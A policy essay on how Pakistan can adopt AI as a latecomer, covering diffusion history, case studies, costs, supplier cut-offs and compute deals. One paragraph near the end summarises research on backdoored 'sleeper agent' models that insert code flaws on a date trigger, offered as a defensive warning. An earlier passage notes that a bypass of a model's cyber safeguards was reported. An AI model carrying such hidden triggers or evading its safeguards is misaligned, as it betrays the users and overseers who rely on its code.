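The best-known case for optimism about latecomers comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argued that latecomers industrialise differently because others have gone first. He still accepted as broadly true Marx's claim that the advanced industrial country shows the less advanced one its future, since nineteenth-century Germany had followed England's path. But in his view, a latecomer can buy the newest machinery without paying for the failed designs that preceded it, and the wider the gap between what it has and what it could import, the faster it can grow once it starts.

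A latecomer can also do without things that seemed essential to the leaders. Private fortunes largely funded the growth of English industry. Germany had fewer of them, so its big banks raised the capital and often supervised the firms too. Russia was too poor even for that, so the state taxed peasants to pay for railways and steelworks. The more backward the country, the larger and more coercive its substitute for private wealth had to be.

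Skipping a stage therefore takes an institution that can raise a lot of money and direct it well. A government that depends on IMF lending cannot tax its population as harshly as the tsar's ministers did, and should not try to. The European countries Gerschenkron studied did industrialise, so his theory is better at explaining how latecomers catch up than at predicting how many will.

### How long technologies have taken to arrive

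In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) measured how quickly 166 countries took up 15 technologies over two centuries. They inferred when each technology arrived in a country from the shape of its usage curve. Use grows steeply just after a technology arrives and then settles into a steadier rise, so a curve that is still flattening points to a late arrival. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention (their 2008 draft gave 47), and the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

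Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles to 6 for the internet. They also estimated that, after a technology arrived, countries outside the West used it on average 47% as intensively as Western countries, allowing for differences in income.

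Adoption lags shrank everywhere, but faster in poor countries. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was about 1.1% shorter in poor countries and 0.8% shorter in the West, while the gap in intensity of use grew by about 0.5%. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the two trends together account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. The estimates assume that usage curves bend in the same way everywhere, and about a third of the country-technology pairs failed the tests for plausible and precise results. Both trends had the same direction in every alternative specification tested.

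A newer study, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), offers some hope that the intensity gap is closing. It added six technologies and found that developing countries used 4G mobile networks at 135% of the rich-country level, but its data for mobile networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people who own no phone. It puts average intensity for the internet at only 44%.

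AI has almost eliminated the arrival lag. A student in Multan can try a new model on the day of its release, provided the supplier serves Pakistan. If the older pattern holds, countries will later diverge in how fully they use AI. In some countries, some people will have tried a chatbot, while in others hospitals, mills and tax offices will have reorganised their work around AI.

### Brazil's computers

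Brazil tried to build its own computer industry. Its military government began restricting imports of small computers in the 1970s, and in October 1984 Congress passed a law that reserved the market for Brazilian-owned firms for eight years. Foreign companies such as IBM kept the mainframe business. By the mid-1980s, local firms supplied about half of the country's computers by value and employed thousands of engineers.

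Brazil's protected manufacturers mostly sold copies of American personal computers, typically at two or three times the price of the originals abroad, so smuggling flourished. The economists Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein later found that the performance Brazilian machines offered for their price had improved quickly but never caught up with the international frontier. Every Brazilian firm that needed a computer bore the cost. The protection also caused a trade dispute, and in 1987 the United States threatened tariffs on about $105 million of Brazilian exports. A 1991 law ended the protection from October 1992, and many of the protected firms closed or switched to selling foreign equipment.

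The clearest success was in banking. Brazilian banks had to clear payments fast because inflation reduced the value of money in transit, and local suppliers who understood this need built them some of the most automated systems of the period.

### South Korea's memory chips

Samsung announced in February 1983 that it would make DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working data. It licensed a design for a 64-kilobit chip from the American firm Micron and had a working version by the end of the year, about four years behind the leaders. The price of a 64-kilobit chip then fell from about $4 in 1984 to about 30 cents in 1985, far below Samsung's costs.

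Samsung's other businesses and cheap, state-directed credit carried it through the losses. Samsung was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed up the prices of Japanese chips shortly before demand recovered. The Korean government paid for more than half of a joint research project on 4-megabit chips, and engineers returning from American companies brought experience that Samsung could not have licensed. The gap narrowed with each generation of chip. In 1992 Samsung developed one of the first 64-megabit chips, and the next year it became the world's largest memory maker.

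### Pakistan's wheat

Pakistan has had its own success as a latecomer, by adapting wheat bred elsewhere. Traditional wheat grew tall, so heavily fertilised plants toppled under the weight of their grain. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug and his colleagues had bred semi-dwarf varieties with short, stiff stems that stayed upright. Pakistan imported about 350 tonnes of this seed in 1965 and about 42,000 tonnes in 1967. Pakistani researchers had meanwhile selected lines that suited local conditions and tastes, including a white-grained variety called Mexipak.

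The new wheat covered about 12,000 acres of what is now Pakistan in 1965–66, 2.4 million in 1967–68 and 6.6 million in 1969–70, when it took up more than 40% of the region's wheat land. At a typical sowing rate, the 1967 shipment would have been enough for only about a million acres. Farmers planted the rest with seed grown in Pakistan.

The wheat harvest rose 59%, from 4.6 million tonnes in 1964–65 to 7.3 million in 1969–70, according to official figures. The area under wheat grew by 17% and the yield per hectare by 36%, so roughly a third of the increase came from extra land and two thirds from higher yields.

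Nobody can say exactly how much of the higher yields came from seed, water or fertiliser, because each depended on the others. Without water and nitrogen, the new seed did little better than the old. Farmers and the government had sunk tens of thousands of tubewells during the 1960s, which let growers water a crop when it needed it. Fertiliser use rose from about 70,000 tonnes of nutrients in 1965–66 to about 300,000 in 1969–70. The new seed spread first in the irrigated districts of Punjab and Sindh, while farmers who relied on rain gained later and less. A support price also assured growers that a large harvest would not ruin them by driving prices down.

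Plant breeders had to keep working after the first varieties because rust, a fungal disease, evolved to attack them. An epidemic in 1978 cut the harvest by about 8%. A country that had imported the seed and dismissed its breeders would have had no way to respond.

### What separated success from failure

All three governments intervened heavily, so state support can't explain the difference. Samsung had to sell its chips abroad at the world price, so its managers knew every month how far behind they were. Brazil's manufacturers sold to customers who could not legally buy anything better. The expiry date in the 1984 law might have imposed some discipline, but eight years was long enough for several generations of computers to become obsolete.

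Pakistan's farmers had as clear a test as Samsung did, because they could compare the new wheat with the old in the next field. They also did not have to wait for Pakistan to learn plant breeding from scratch. Local effort went into wheat selection, wells, fertiliser and prices, which foreigners could not provide or had no reason to. Brazil's bank systems fit the same pattern.

Three cases can't establish a general rule, and these are famous partly because their outcomes were clear. Taiwan and Singapore also built electronics industries while remaining open to foreign firms, whereas most countries that tried to enter the memory chip industry failed or made little progress.

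### When the frontier moves in months

Falling prices make the Brazilian approach much more dangerous in AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

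If computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 25% a year in the 1980s, a Brazilian firm three years behind would have had to charge about 2.4 times the foreign price, which is in line with what customers paid. If AI costs fall 13-fold a year, a developer has the same disadvantage when it is four months behind, and its costs are 13 times as high as the leader's when it is a year behind.

Samsung's way of catching up also looks harder to repeat in AI. A generation of memory chips lasted about three years, so a firm that missed one had time to prepare for the next, and even the leaders had to build new factories for each one. AI generations last months. If a takeoff happens, the leaders will be using their current models to develop the next ones, an advantage no chipmaker had in 1983.

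The wheat case applies best to AI because users can copy an open-weight model locally after a single delivery, as they can with seed, and adapt it without knowing how to create one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its benchmark index.

Other estimates put open models further behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI safety institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a gap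 of six to seven months.

For planning, Pakistan should assume a lag of six months to a year. That is short compared with a 42-year adoption lag, and most government work, such as translating a notice or sorting complaints, doesn't need the newest model anyway. But these figures all leave out the companies' unreleased models, and a lag of the same length would do more harm during a takeoff. The wheat came from publicly and charitably funded breeders who wanted it to spread, whereas the companies that release open-weight models could stop doing so. Storing a copy would insure against this, since the copy would keep working, but it would become outdated, as Mexipak did.

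### When waiting a year pays

The 13-fold figure is an average over benchmarks and over a model's life. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall fastest just after a capability first appears, by 66% a quarter, and by 32% a quarter two years later. A buyer who waits six months therefore pays about 88% less for a brand-new capability and about 54% less for a two-year-old one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall fall of five to ten times a year, and cites earlier estimates for two mathematics tests that range from 3 to 24 times. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact.

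A reader who commented on their article made the more practical objection that a benchmark score measures the cost of an answer, but an office also pays for retries, checking and the person who signs off the result, and these costs fall much more slowly. The calculation below allows for this.

Take a one-off project that costs *C* today. A share *s* of that is payment for AI, whose price falls by a factor of *k* in a year, and the rest is staff, equipment and checking, whose price stays the same. Waiting a year saves *sC*(1 − 1/*k*) and forfeits a year's benefit from the finished project. The government should wait only if the saving is larger. For a project that costs $10 million, the saving is:

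| | AI price falls 13-fold | AI price falls 4.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| AI is 80% of the cost | $7.4 million | $6.3 million |
| AI is 20% of the cost | $1.8 million | $1.6 million |

Suppose the benefit is $3 million a year. A provincial government that wants a model to transcribe millions of old land records, with only spot checks by people, is in the top row and should wait. A health department that wants to give clinics an AI assistant will spend most of its money on devices, training and supervision, so it is probably in the bottom row and should start now. The share of spending that goes to AI matters far more here than which estimate of how fast prices fall is right.

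Under the rule, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. After a year at the faster rate, the AI part of the land-records project would cost about $0.6 million. Another year's delay would save less than that and forfeit another $3 million.

The calculation is different for an exporter because lost customers may not come back. For example, a Lahore software firm might have to spend $1 million on AI this year to match its rivals' bids, or wait and lose contracts that earn it $300,000 a year in profit. Waiting is the right choice if the clients return next year, but if they stay away for five years, the firm gives up $1.5 million to save $1 million. The break-even point is a little over three years, which is about how long outsourcing contracts often run.

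Cyber defence is the clearest case for buying early. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Criminals can already download that model. A ministry that waits a year for cheaper defensive tools leaves its systems exposed while attacks get cheaper too.

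States gain nothing by delaying work such as wiring a district hospital, cleaning up land titles or recording Pashto speech, because AI does not make it much cheaper and it will cost about the same next year. A small pilot is worth running even where the full project should wait, since officials who have tried a system on one district's records will write a better contract for the other districts.

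### Pakistan's plans for models and applications

Pakistan's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), from the Ministry of IT & Telecom, covers both building and adapting AI. It aims for about 50 new AI models a year on open platforms, a national network of computing centres, and access to data and computing for at least 100 academic institutions. It also lists applications for schools, clinics, farms, factories and land records. Separately, the mobile operator Jazz agreed in 2024 to develop an Urdu language model with a state technology agency and a public university.

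Training a national model from scratch does badly on these tests. *The High Stakes of Pakistan's Push for AI Sovereignty* (Umer, 2026) describes a $1 billion government investment in AI and a data centre in Karachi with roughly 3,000 accelerators. If all of these were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of their top speed, they could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, in about eight weeks, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $8 million, plus salaries, data and failed attempts. It would occupy the whole centre for those weeks and give Pakistan the equivalent of a model it can download for free. Matching the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, would take the same chips about 21 months, based on Epoch AI's rough estimate.

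Umer, a clinician and researcher at Aga Khan University Hospital, also rejects building huge models from scratch. He recommends distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one and then runs on domestic machines. This is the right direction, but his examples make it look too easy. He cites a Berkeley team that recreated an OpenAI reasoning model for $450, and a Stanford team that spent less than $50. Both teams fine-tuned an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so their budgets left out the millions already spent developing it. They also tested the results mainly on mathematics and similar problems.

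The best argument for a national model is language, because foreign developers have little commercial reason to work on Sindhi, Balochi or Pashto. A court may also not want to send its files abroad. Pakistan could address both problems without training a model from scratch. It could collect speech and text in its own languages, publish tests of how well each model handles them, and fine-tune whichever open-weight model does best. The data and tests would still be useful when a better model came out. A university might reasonably train small models to teach its students how the process works, and should count the cost as education spending.

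The policy's funding rules favour adapting existing models, whether or not that was the intention. They allow up to Rs1 million (about $3,600) per project for at least 400 projects a year, which is enough to fine-tune a small model but not to train a large one. The target of 50 models a year is much less useful. The ministry could reach it without helping any farmers, because a student can fine-tune and upload a model in an afternoon.

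The Digital Rights Foundation (2025), a Pakistani advocacy group, criticised the policy in *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* a month after the cabinet approved it. It called several of the short-term targets impractical because eight months of 2025 had already passed with little sign of progress. It also found no licensing terms for the 50 models and no clear account of how officials would choose which projects to fund. The second gap matters more, because if a committee chooses projects in private, firms will compete for its favour instead of for users.

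That danger is greatest in a clause that offers subsidies and tax exemptions to industries for adopting AI while giving local products priority over imports. The clause is far milder than Brazil's ban and tells officials to consider the effect on the market, but a textile mill that accepts a worse quality-control system to get a tax break will compete less well with mills in Bangladesh. If the government wants to favour local firms, it could require them to match the best freely available model on a public test, repeated every six months. Any firm that failed would lose the preference at once.

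Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests a similar division for middle powers that want to avoid depending on one supplier: adapt several open-weight models, build real independence only in critical areas such as defence and essential infrastructure, and accept dependence elsewhere. It says this approach suits countries with deep technical expertise, such as Singapore and Japan. Pakistan has less of that expertise, but it could begin with a permanent team of perhaps 30 engineers who test new models, adapt the useful ones and advise ministries on when to buy. At $40,000 each, their salaries would total $1.2 million a year, less than a sixth of the cost of the eight-week training run.

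## Keeping access to frontier models when a supplier can cut it off

Open-weight models can handle most routine government work. For the hardest tasks, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid, a ministry will still want a frontier model that runs on a supplier's servers. The supplier or its home government can withdraw that service overnight. In June 2026 an American order led to the shutdown of two frontier models at once, and users in every country lost access.

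### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work under Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, or 2:21 on Saturday morning in Karachi, Anthropic received a directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a second model, whether inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in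 real time, it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

The government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor and that other public models could already do the same things. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it later named the models it had tested, so others could check. It also objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Foreign customers had no say in the dispute, and it made no difference to them which side was right.

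The government reversed the order in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that a Commerce Department letter of 26 June cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security weaknesses on its own initiative, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government when it found misuse of its systems.

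Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after about 18 days, with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. A ministry that had tested its software on the June version would have had to test it again.

Mythos 5 remained unavailable to most of the world. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban had also covered cyber defenders from international partners. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing access for foreign partners with the US government. A week later, only some "trusted" US organisations could use it.

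Access has since widened. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model was available in the company's security product. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November for approved security and life-science organisations, and TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that a firm doing general software work cannot get access to it. On 30 November, Anthropic opened it to verified American government teams on a government cloud service, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). A Pakistani bank or power company would have to apply and could be refused, even though no export order blocks its access.

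Other companies also release models in stages. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the day Mythos 5 was partially cleared. Anthropic has also promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models before their broad release. The next restriction may therefore come before a model goes on sale, in which case foreign users would lose no existing service and might not know what they were missing.

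The June cutoff was a mild test of dependence on a supplier because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few organisations could have come to rely on it, and any that had could fall back on older models. An order covering everything a supplier offers would do far more damage to a ministry that had used its models for two years.

The next shutdown may also last longer for foreigners. American customers lost Fable 5 too, which gave them a reason to press for its return. If suppliers learn to verify nationality, they could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and Americans would no longer have that reason. A programmer in Lahore could then lose coding tools that his American client's staff still use.

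### American rules on foreign access

No general US rule now bars Pakistanis from using frontier models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on certain model weights (a model's trained parameters), but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new regulation, in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds most of the rule, including the export classification for weights. The new regulation mainly targets Chinese companies that use advanced American chips through data centres in other countries.

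This gives foreign users little protection. The June order was a letter to one company, sent ten days after an executive order had described government review of frontier models as voluntary. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the letter the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department had said a year earlier that it would not enforce the rule on weights, so rescinding that rule probably does not prevent another such letter.

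Anthropic has called for a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Published criteria might at least give foreign customers some warning of what could trigger a ban.

### Chinese models as an alternative

Chinese models are the obvious substitute because many are cheap and open-weight, but Beijing has not decided how much access to allow abroad. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July that officials had spent a month discussing possible limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered closed and open models, including some that were unreleased. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said the limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

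On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating this as a promise, because Xi next called for security and control. Webster thinks open release still benefits China because it attracts investment and talent, puts Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and suits start-ups that have too few chips to serve every user themselves. But he finds it entirely plausible that a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests could tip Beijing towards control. A takeoff would bring that shift closer.

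China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that they would cover deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not using Chinese models through websites, apps or an API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would get simplified licensing. But Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of core large models trained on sensitive national data. An analyst it quotes says that "important" large models fall into the restricted category.

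Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out, and the requirement applies until final rules replace it. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November.

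The draft is milder than the July talks suggested. But it creates a list to which Beijing could add future models. Pakistan can reduce this risk by downloading the best available models now.

### The Karachi reactor

Pakistan has already lost a foreign supplier of a critical technology. Canadian General Electric built the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant, a 137-megawatt reactor that began commercial operation in 1972 with Canadian fuel. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada then demanded stricter safeguards from its other customers. Pakistan, which had secretly started its own weapons programme, refused, and in December 1976 Canada stopped supplying fuel, spare parts and technical help.

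The operators kept the reactor going by using their remaining Canadian fuel sparingly. Engineers made some parts in local workshops and found others elsewhere. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission built a factory at Kundian, in Punjab, to make fuel from Pakistani uranium. This fuel first went into the reactor in 1980, more than three years after the cut-off, and did not fill the whole core until about 1990. The reactor ran until 2021.

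The reactor stayed open, but over its lifetime it generated less than 30% of what it would have produced at constant full power. A plant of this size generates about 360 gigawatt-hours a year at 30%, compared with 840 at 70%, a reasonable target for a reactor of this type. The embargo explains only part of the shortfall, since the plant also suffered from ageing equipment, problems with its seawater cooling and an unstable grid. Until limited outside help resumed around 1990, the plant also missed years of safety improvements that other owners of Canadian reactors received.

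Pakistan kept the reactor because it stood on Pakistani soil and local engineers knew how to run it. An open-weight model on domestic machines has the same advantage over one on a supplier's servers. Canada's demands also gave Pakistan about two years' warning, whereas Anthropic's customers had none.

The precedent is misleading about how long a substitute can take. The Kundian fuel was worth having despite the delay because electricity was as useful in 1990 as in 1976. A replacement AI model that took as long would be obsolete when it arrived, so Pakistan needs to have its substitute running before a cut-off.

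### Preparing for a cut-off

The first task is to list every government system and every critical private system that uses a frontier model, directly or indirectly. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check sales platforms and coding tools, which may call a model the buyer never chose. The Ministry of IT could require this list from federal departments, and regulators could request it from banks, hospitals and power companies.

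Officials should then rank the uses by the harm of losing them. A first version for Pakistan might look like this:

| Use | Harm if the model disappears | Longest tolerable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws in critical software | Attackers find the flaws first | Hours |
| Checking prescriptions in hospitals | Missed errors, slower treatment | Hours |
| Screening bank payments for fraud | Theft, or blocked payments | One day |
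| Writing code for export clients | Missed deadlines, lost contracts | Three days |
| Translating notices and sorting complaints | A backlog | Two weeks |

Uses that protect lives come first. A state can rank the rest by multiplying the loss per day by the number of days a switch would take. A fraud-screening system that loses $200,000 a day and takes two days to switch would cost $400,000. A customs system that loses $30,000 a day but takes 40 days to switch would cost $1.2 million, so it ranks higher.

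Software exporters belong on the list because Pakistan needs their dollars. At last year's rate, the industry earns about $227 million in 18 days, the length of June's interruption. If losing access to its best models cut output by a fifth, another interruption that long would cost roughly $45 million, not counting business from clients who left for good.

Contracts come next. No American company can promise to defy its own government, and a clause requiring 90 days' notice would have been useless on 12 June. But a buyer can demand:

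- at least six months' notice before the supplier retires a model for commercial reasons
- notice within an hour of any government order that affects the service
- an automatic transfer to the supplier's best model that the order does not cover
- refunds of money paid in advance, and continued access to stored files and records
- help with any application for a licence or exemption

The third term would have helped most in June, because Anthropic's older models stayed available. Pakistan should sign one federal contract that provinces and state companies can join, because a single department is too small a customer to get these terms. Some governments may also get firmer guarantees by hosting a supplier's data centres.

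Governments must also be able to switch their software from one supplier's model to another's. Each application should send its requests to a government gateway, a program that passes them on to whichever model officials have selected. Engineers can then change suppliers in one place instead of rewriting dozens of systems. They should avoid features that only one company offers and keep their instructions, documents and tests on government machines. The gateway should specify the exact model version, so that a supplier's update doesn't suddenly change how hospital software behaves.

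A second American supplier adds less security than it seems to, because one government order could cut off both. Suppose each of two companies has a 5% chance of cutting Pakistan off in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. But if four of those five percentage points come from government orders that would cover both companies, the chance of losing both is about 4%. A Chinese online service diversifies the risk better, though ministries shouldn't send it files they wouldn't want Beijing to read. The same caution applies to American services. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it introduced a requirement to retain customer data for 30 days.

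Storing open-weight models within the country is cheap. A trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. The archive should also contain the software that runs the model, the drivers for the chips and the licence terms, because the weights alone are useless. Two copies in different cities would protect against fire and theft. Every three months, engineers should run the stored models on a few hundred real tasks from each critical use and record how many results an official would accept.

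The gateway's managers can test these arrangements by blocking the main supplier without warning, then timing how long each service takes to resume and counting the errors. The first drill should be in office hours on a low-risk service, and a later one could start early on a Saturday morning. At least once a year, one department should use the fallback for a full week, because a short drill can miss problems that staff would tolerate for an hour but not for days. The managers also need written authority to order a switch without waiting for a minister.

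### Sizing a fallback service

A service for 50,000 federal and provincial officials is a reasonable start. Models process text as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. The estimate assumes that:

- 60% of the officials, or 30,000, use the service on a working day.
- Each of them makes 20 requests, with an average of 3,000 tokens of questions and documents going in and 500 tokens coming out.
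- A fifth of the day's work falls in the busiest hour.
- The model has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses roughly 32 billion for each token, like Kimi K2.5.
- A server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators can read 20,000 tokens a second or write 4,000.

The last assumption matters most. In 2025 DeepSeek reported almost four times these speeds for a model of similar design, but its engineers had carefully tuned a large cluster. A new government team is unlikely to match them.

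The officials would send 1.8 billion tokens a day and receive 300 million. In the busiest hour, the service would have to read 100,000 tokens a second, which takes five servers, and write about 16,700, which takes just over four. The service would need ten working servers, plus one spare for every five, for a total of 12 servers, or 96 accelerators.

| Case | Working servers | Accelerators, with spares |
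|---|---|---|
| Estimate above | 10 | 96 |
| Half the text is in Urdu and takes twice as many tokens | 14 | 136 |
| Answers average 2,000 tokens instead of 500 | 22 | 216 |

The third case is quite likely, because many models write out long reasoning before they answer. Agents would be even harder to support. If 1,500 officials each ran an agent that used 5 million tokens a day, together they would use 7.5 billion tokens a day, more than three times as much as everything else combined. In a cut-off, the managers would have to ration agents, giving priority to the highest-ranked uses.

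Twelve servers at about $350,000 each would cost $4.2 million, and networking and power equipment might bring the total to $5.3 million. That fits Webster's remark that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware. With the equipment cost spread over four years, plus $180,000 a year for electricity and ten engineers at $40,000 a year each, the service would cost about $1.9 million a year, or $38 per official.

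The same volume of work on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $26,400 a day, or $6.6 million over 250 working days. This estimate uses the list prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, without discounts for repeated text. Pakistan should use the fallback every day for tasks the fallback can do well enough, to save money and let engineers find faults before an emergency.

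The 96 accelerators equal about 3% of those in the Karachi data centre that Umer describes. The government could reserve capacity there, but it should own at least the servers for the most critical uses. It should also buy early, because a licence application made during a crisis might come too late. The November regulation restores licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, including Pakistan's group, which the United States lists over missile proliferation.

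Spare parts are a problem here too, as they were at the reactor. If a tenth of the accelerators failed each year, or about ten, the 16 in the two spare servers would replace them for around 20 months, provided engineers could move accelerators between machines.

### What the fallback can't do

The fallback would be weaker than the service it replaced, and programmers working on difficult systems would notice most. The gap would widen if the cut-off also stopped new open-weight releases. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, a copy that was six months behind when releases stopped would be 18 months behind a year later, a gap equal to three years of progress at the old pace.

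Running a model domestically also doesn't make it safe, because its developer could have trained it to misbehave in particular circumstances. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 but to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Ordinary tests would probably miss a trigger that nobody thought to try, so people or separate tools should check any code the fallback model writes for critical systems. The software that runs the model can also have flaws. To limit the harm from either problem, the service should have no direct connection to the internet and no power to make payments, delete records or change other systems.

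A stored model also goes out of date. Its training data won't include a tax law passed later, though engineers can connect it to current legal texts and official records. They can't add new skills this way, which would matter most in cyber defence, where attackers might have a newer model. Pakistan's National CERT should apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programme now. If it is refused, the government will at least know that it needs another source of help before the next serious software flaw appears.

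## Negotiating for computing power

The fallback service's 96 accelerators would fit in one room, and Pakistan could pay for them out of an ordinary budget. Universities, start-ups, hospitals and any wide use of agents would need thousands. At that scale a government usually has to strike a compute deal, trading money, electricity, land or political commitments for chips, data centres or reserved computing time. It can rent capacity abroad, buy chips, host a data centre that a foreign company owns, or share a regional facility.

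### Four routes

The table compares the routes for 1,000 accelerators similar to Nvidia's H200. It uses the earlier figures of $2 per chip-hour to rent and about $55,000 per chip to buy, including servers and networking. The times are rough estimates.

| Route | Cost to Pakistan | Time to start | Who can switch it off | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | $17.5 million a year | Days or weeks | The provider, its home government or the host government | The host country's and the provider's |
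| Buying chips | $55 million at the start, then about $2 million a year for power | 6 to 18 months | Pakistan, though the seller can withhold spares and updates | Pakistan's, plus American re-export rules |
| Hosting a foreign-owned site | Land, power, tax breaks and any guarantees | 2 to 3 years | The owner, its home government, or Pakistan by cutting the power | Pakistan's on the site, American rules for the chips, often foreign arbitration for the contract |
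| Sharing a regional facility | A share of the purchase price | 3 years or more | The host state | The host's, unless a treaty says otherwise |

Renting computing power is the fastest route and needs no American licence. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the US government has held since 2009 that giving someone remote use of a computer is not an export. The November 2026 regulation narrowed that position, but mainly for companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Pakistan is not under such an embargo, so a university in Lahore can still rent H200s in Frankfurt.

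Renting is risky because a foreign law can end the service. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara, although neither India nor the United States had. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara sued in Delhi. Distance is also a risk. Capacity in the Gulf would be closer to Karachi than capacity in Frankfurt, but in April 2026 Iran threatened the region's internet cables.

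Buying chips saves money over renting only if they stay busy. An owned accelerator costs about $15,700 a year, including power and the purchase price spread over four years, but not staff. Renting one around the clock at $2 an hour costs $17,500, so a buyer saves money only by using its chips more than about 90% of the time. At $3 an hour, the threshold is 60%. Few government departments reach even 60%. As with the fallback service, the best reason to own some chips is that no foreign company can turn them off.

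The best model for sharing computing power is LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland that the European Union and a group of mostly northern European countries paid for together. The EU controls half of the computing time, and the partner countries divide the rest in proportion to what they contributed. It worked well, but the machine took more than three years to reach full operation after the EU chose the site in 2019. A shared site also puts the other members' data under the host country's law. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign states run "data embassies" on its soil under their own law, which would solve this problem if the Saudi government could be trusted to honour it in a crisis.

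### American chip export rules

Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates alongside Pakistan among the countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Both Gulf states still got their chips, so a listed country can reach a deal, but officials in Washington decide each case.

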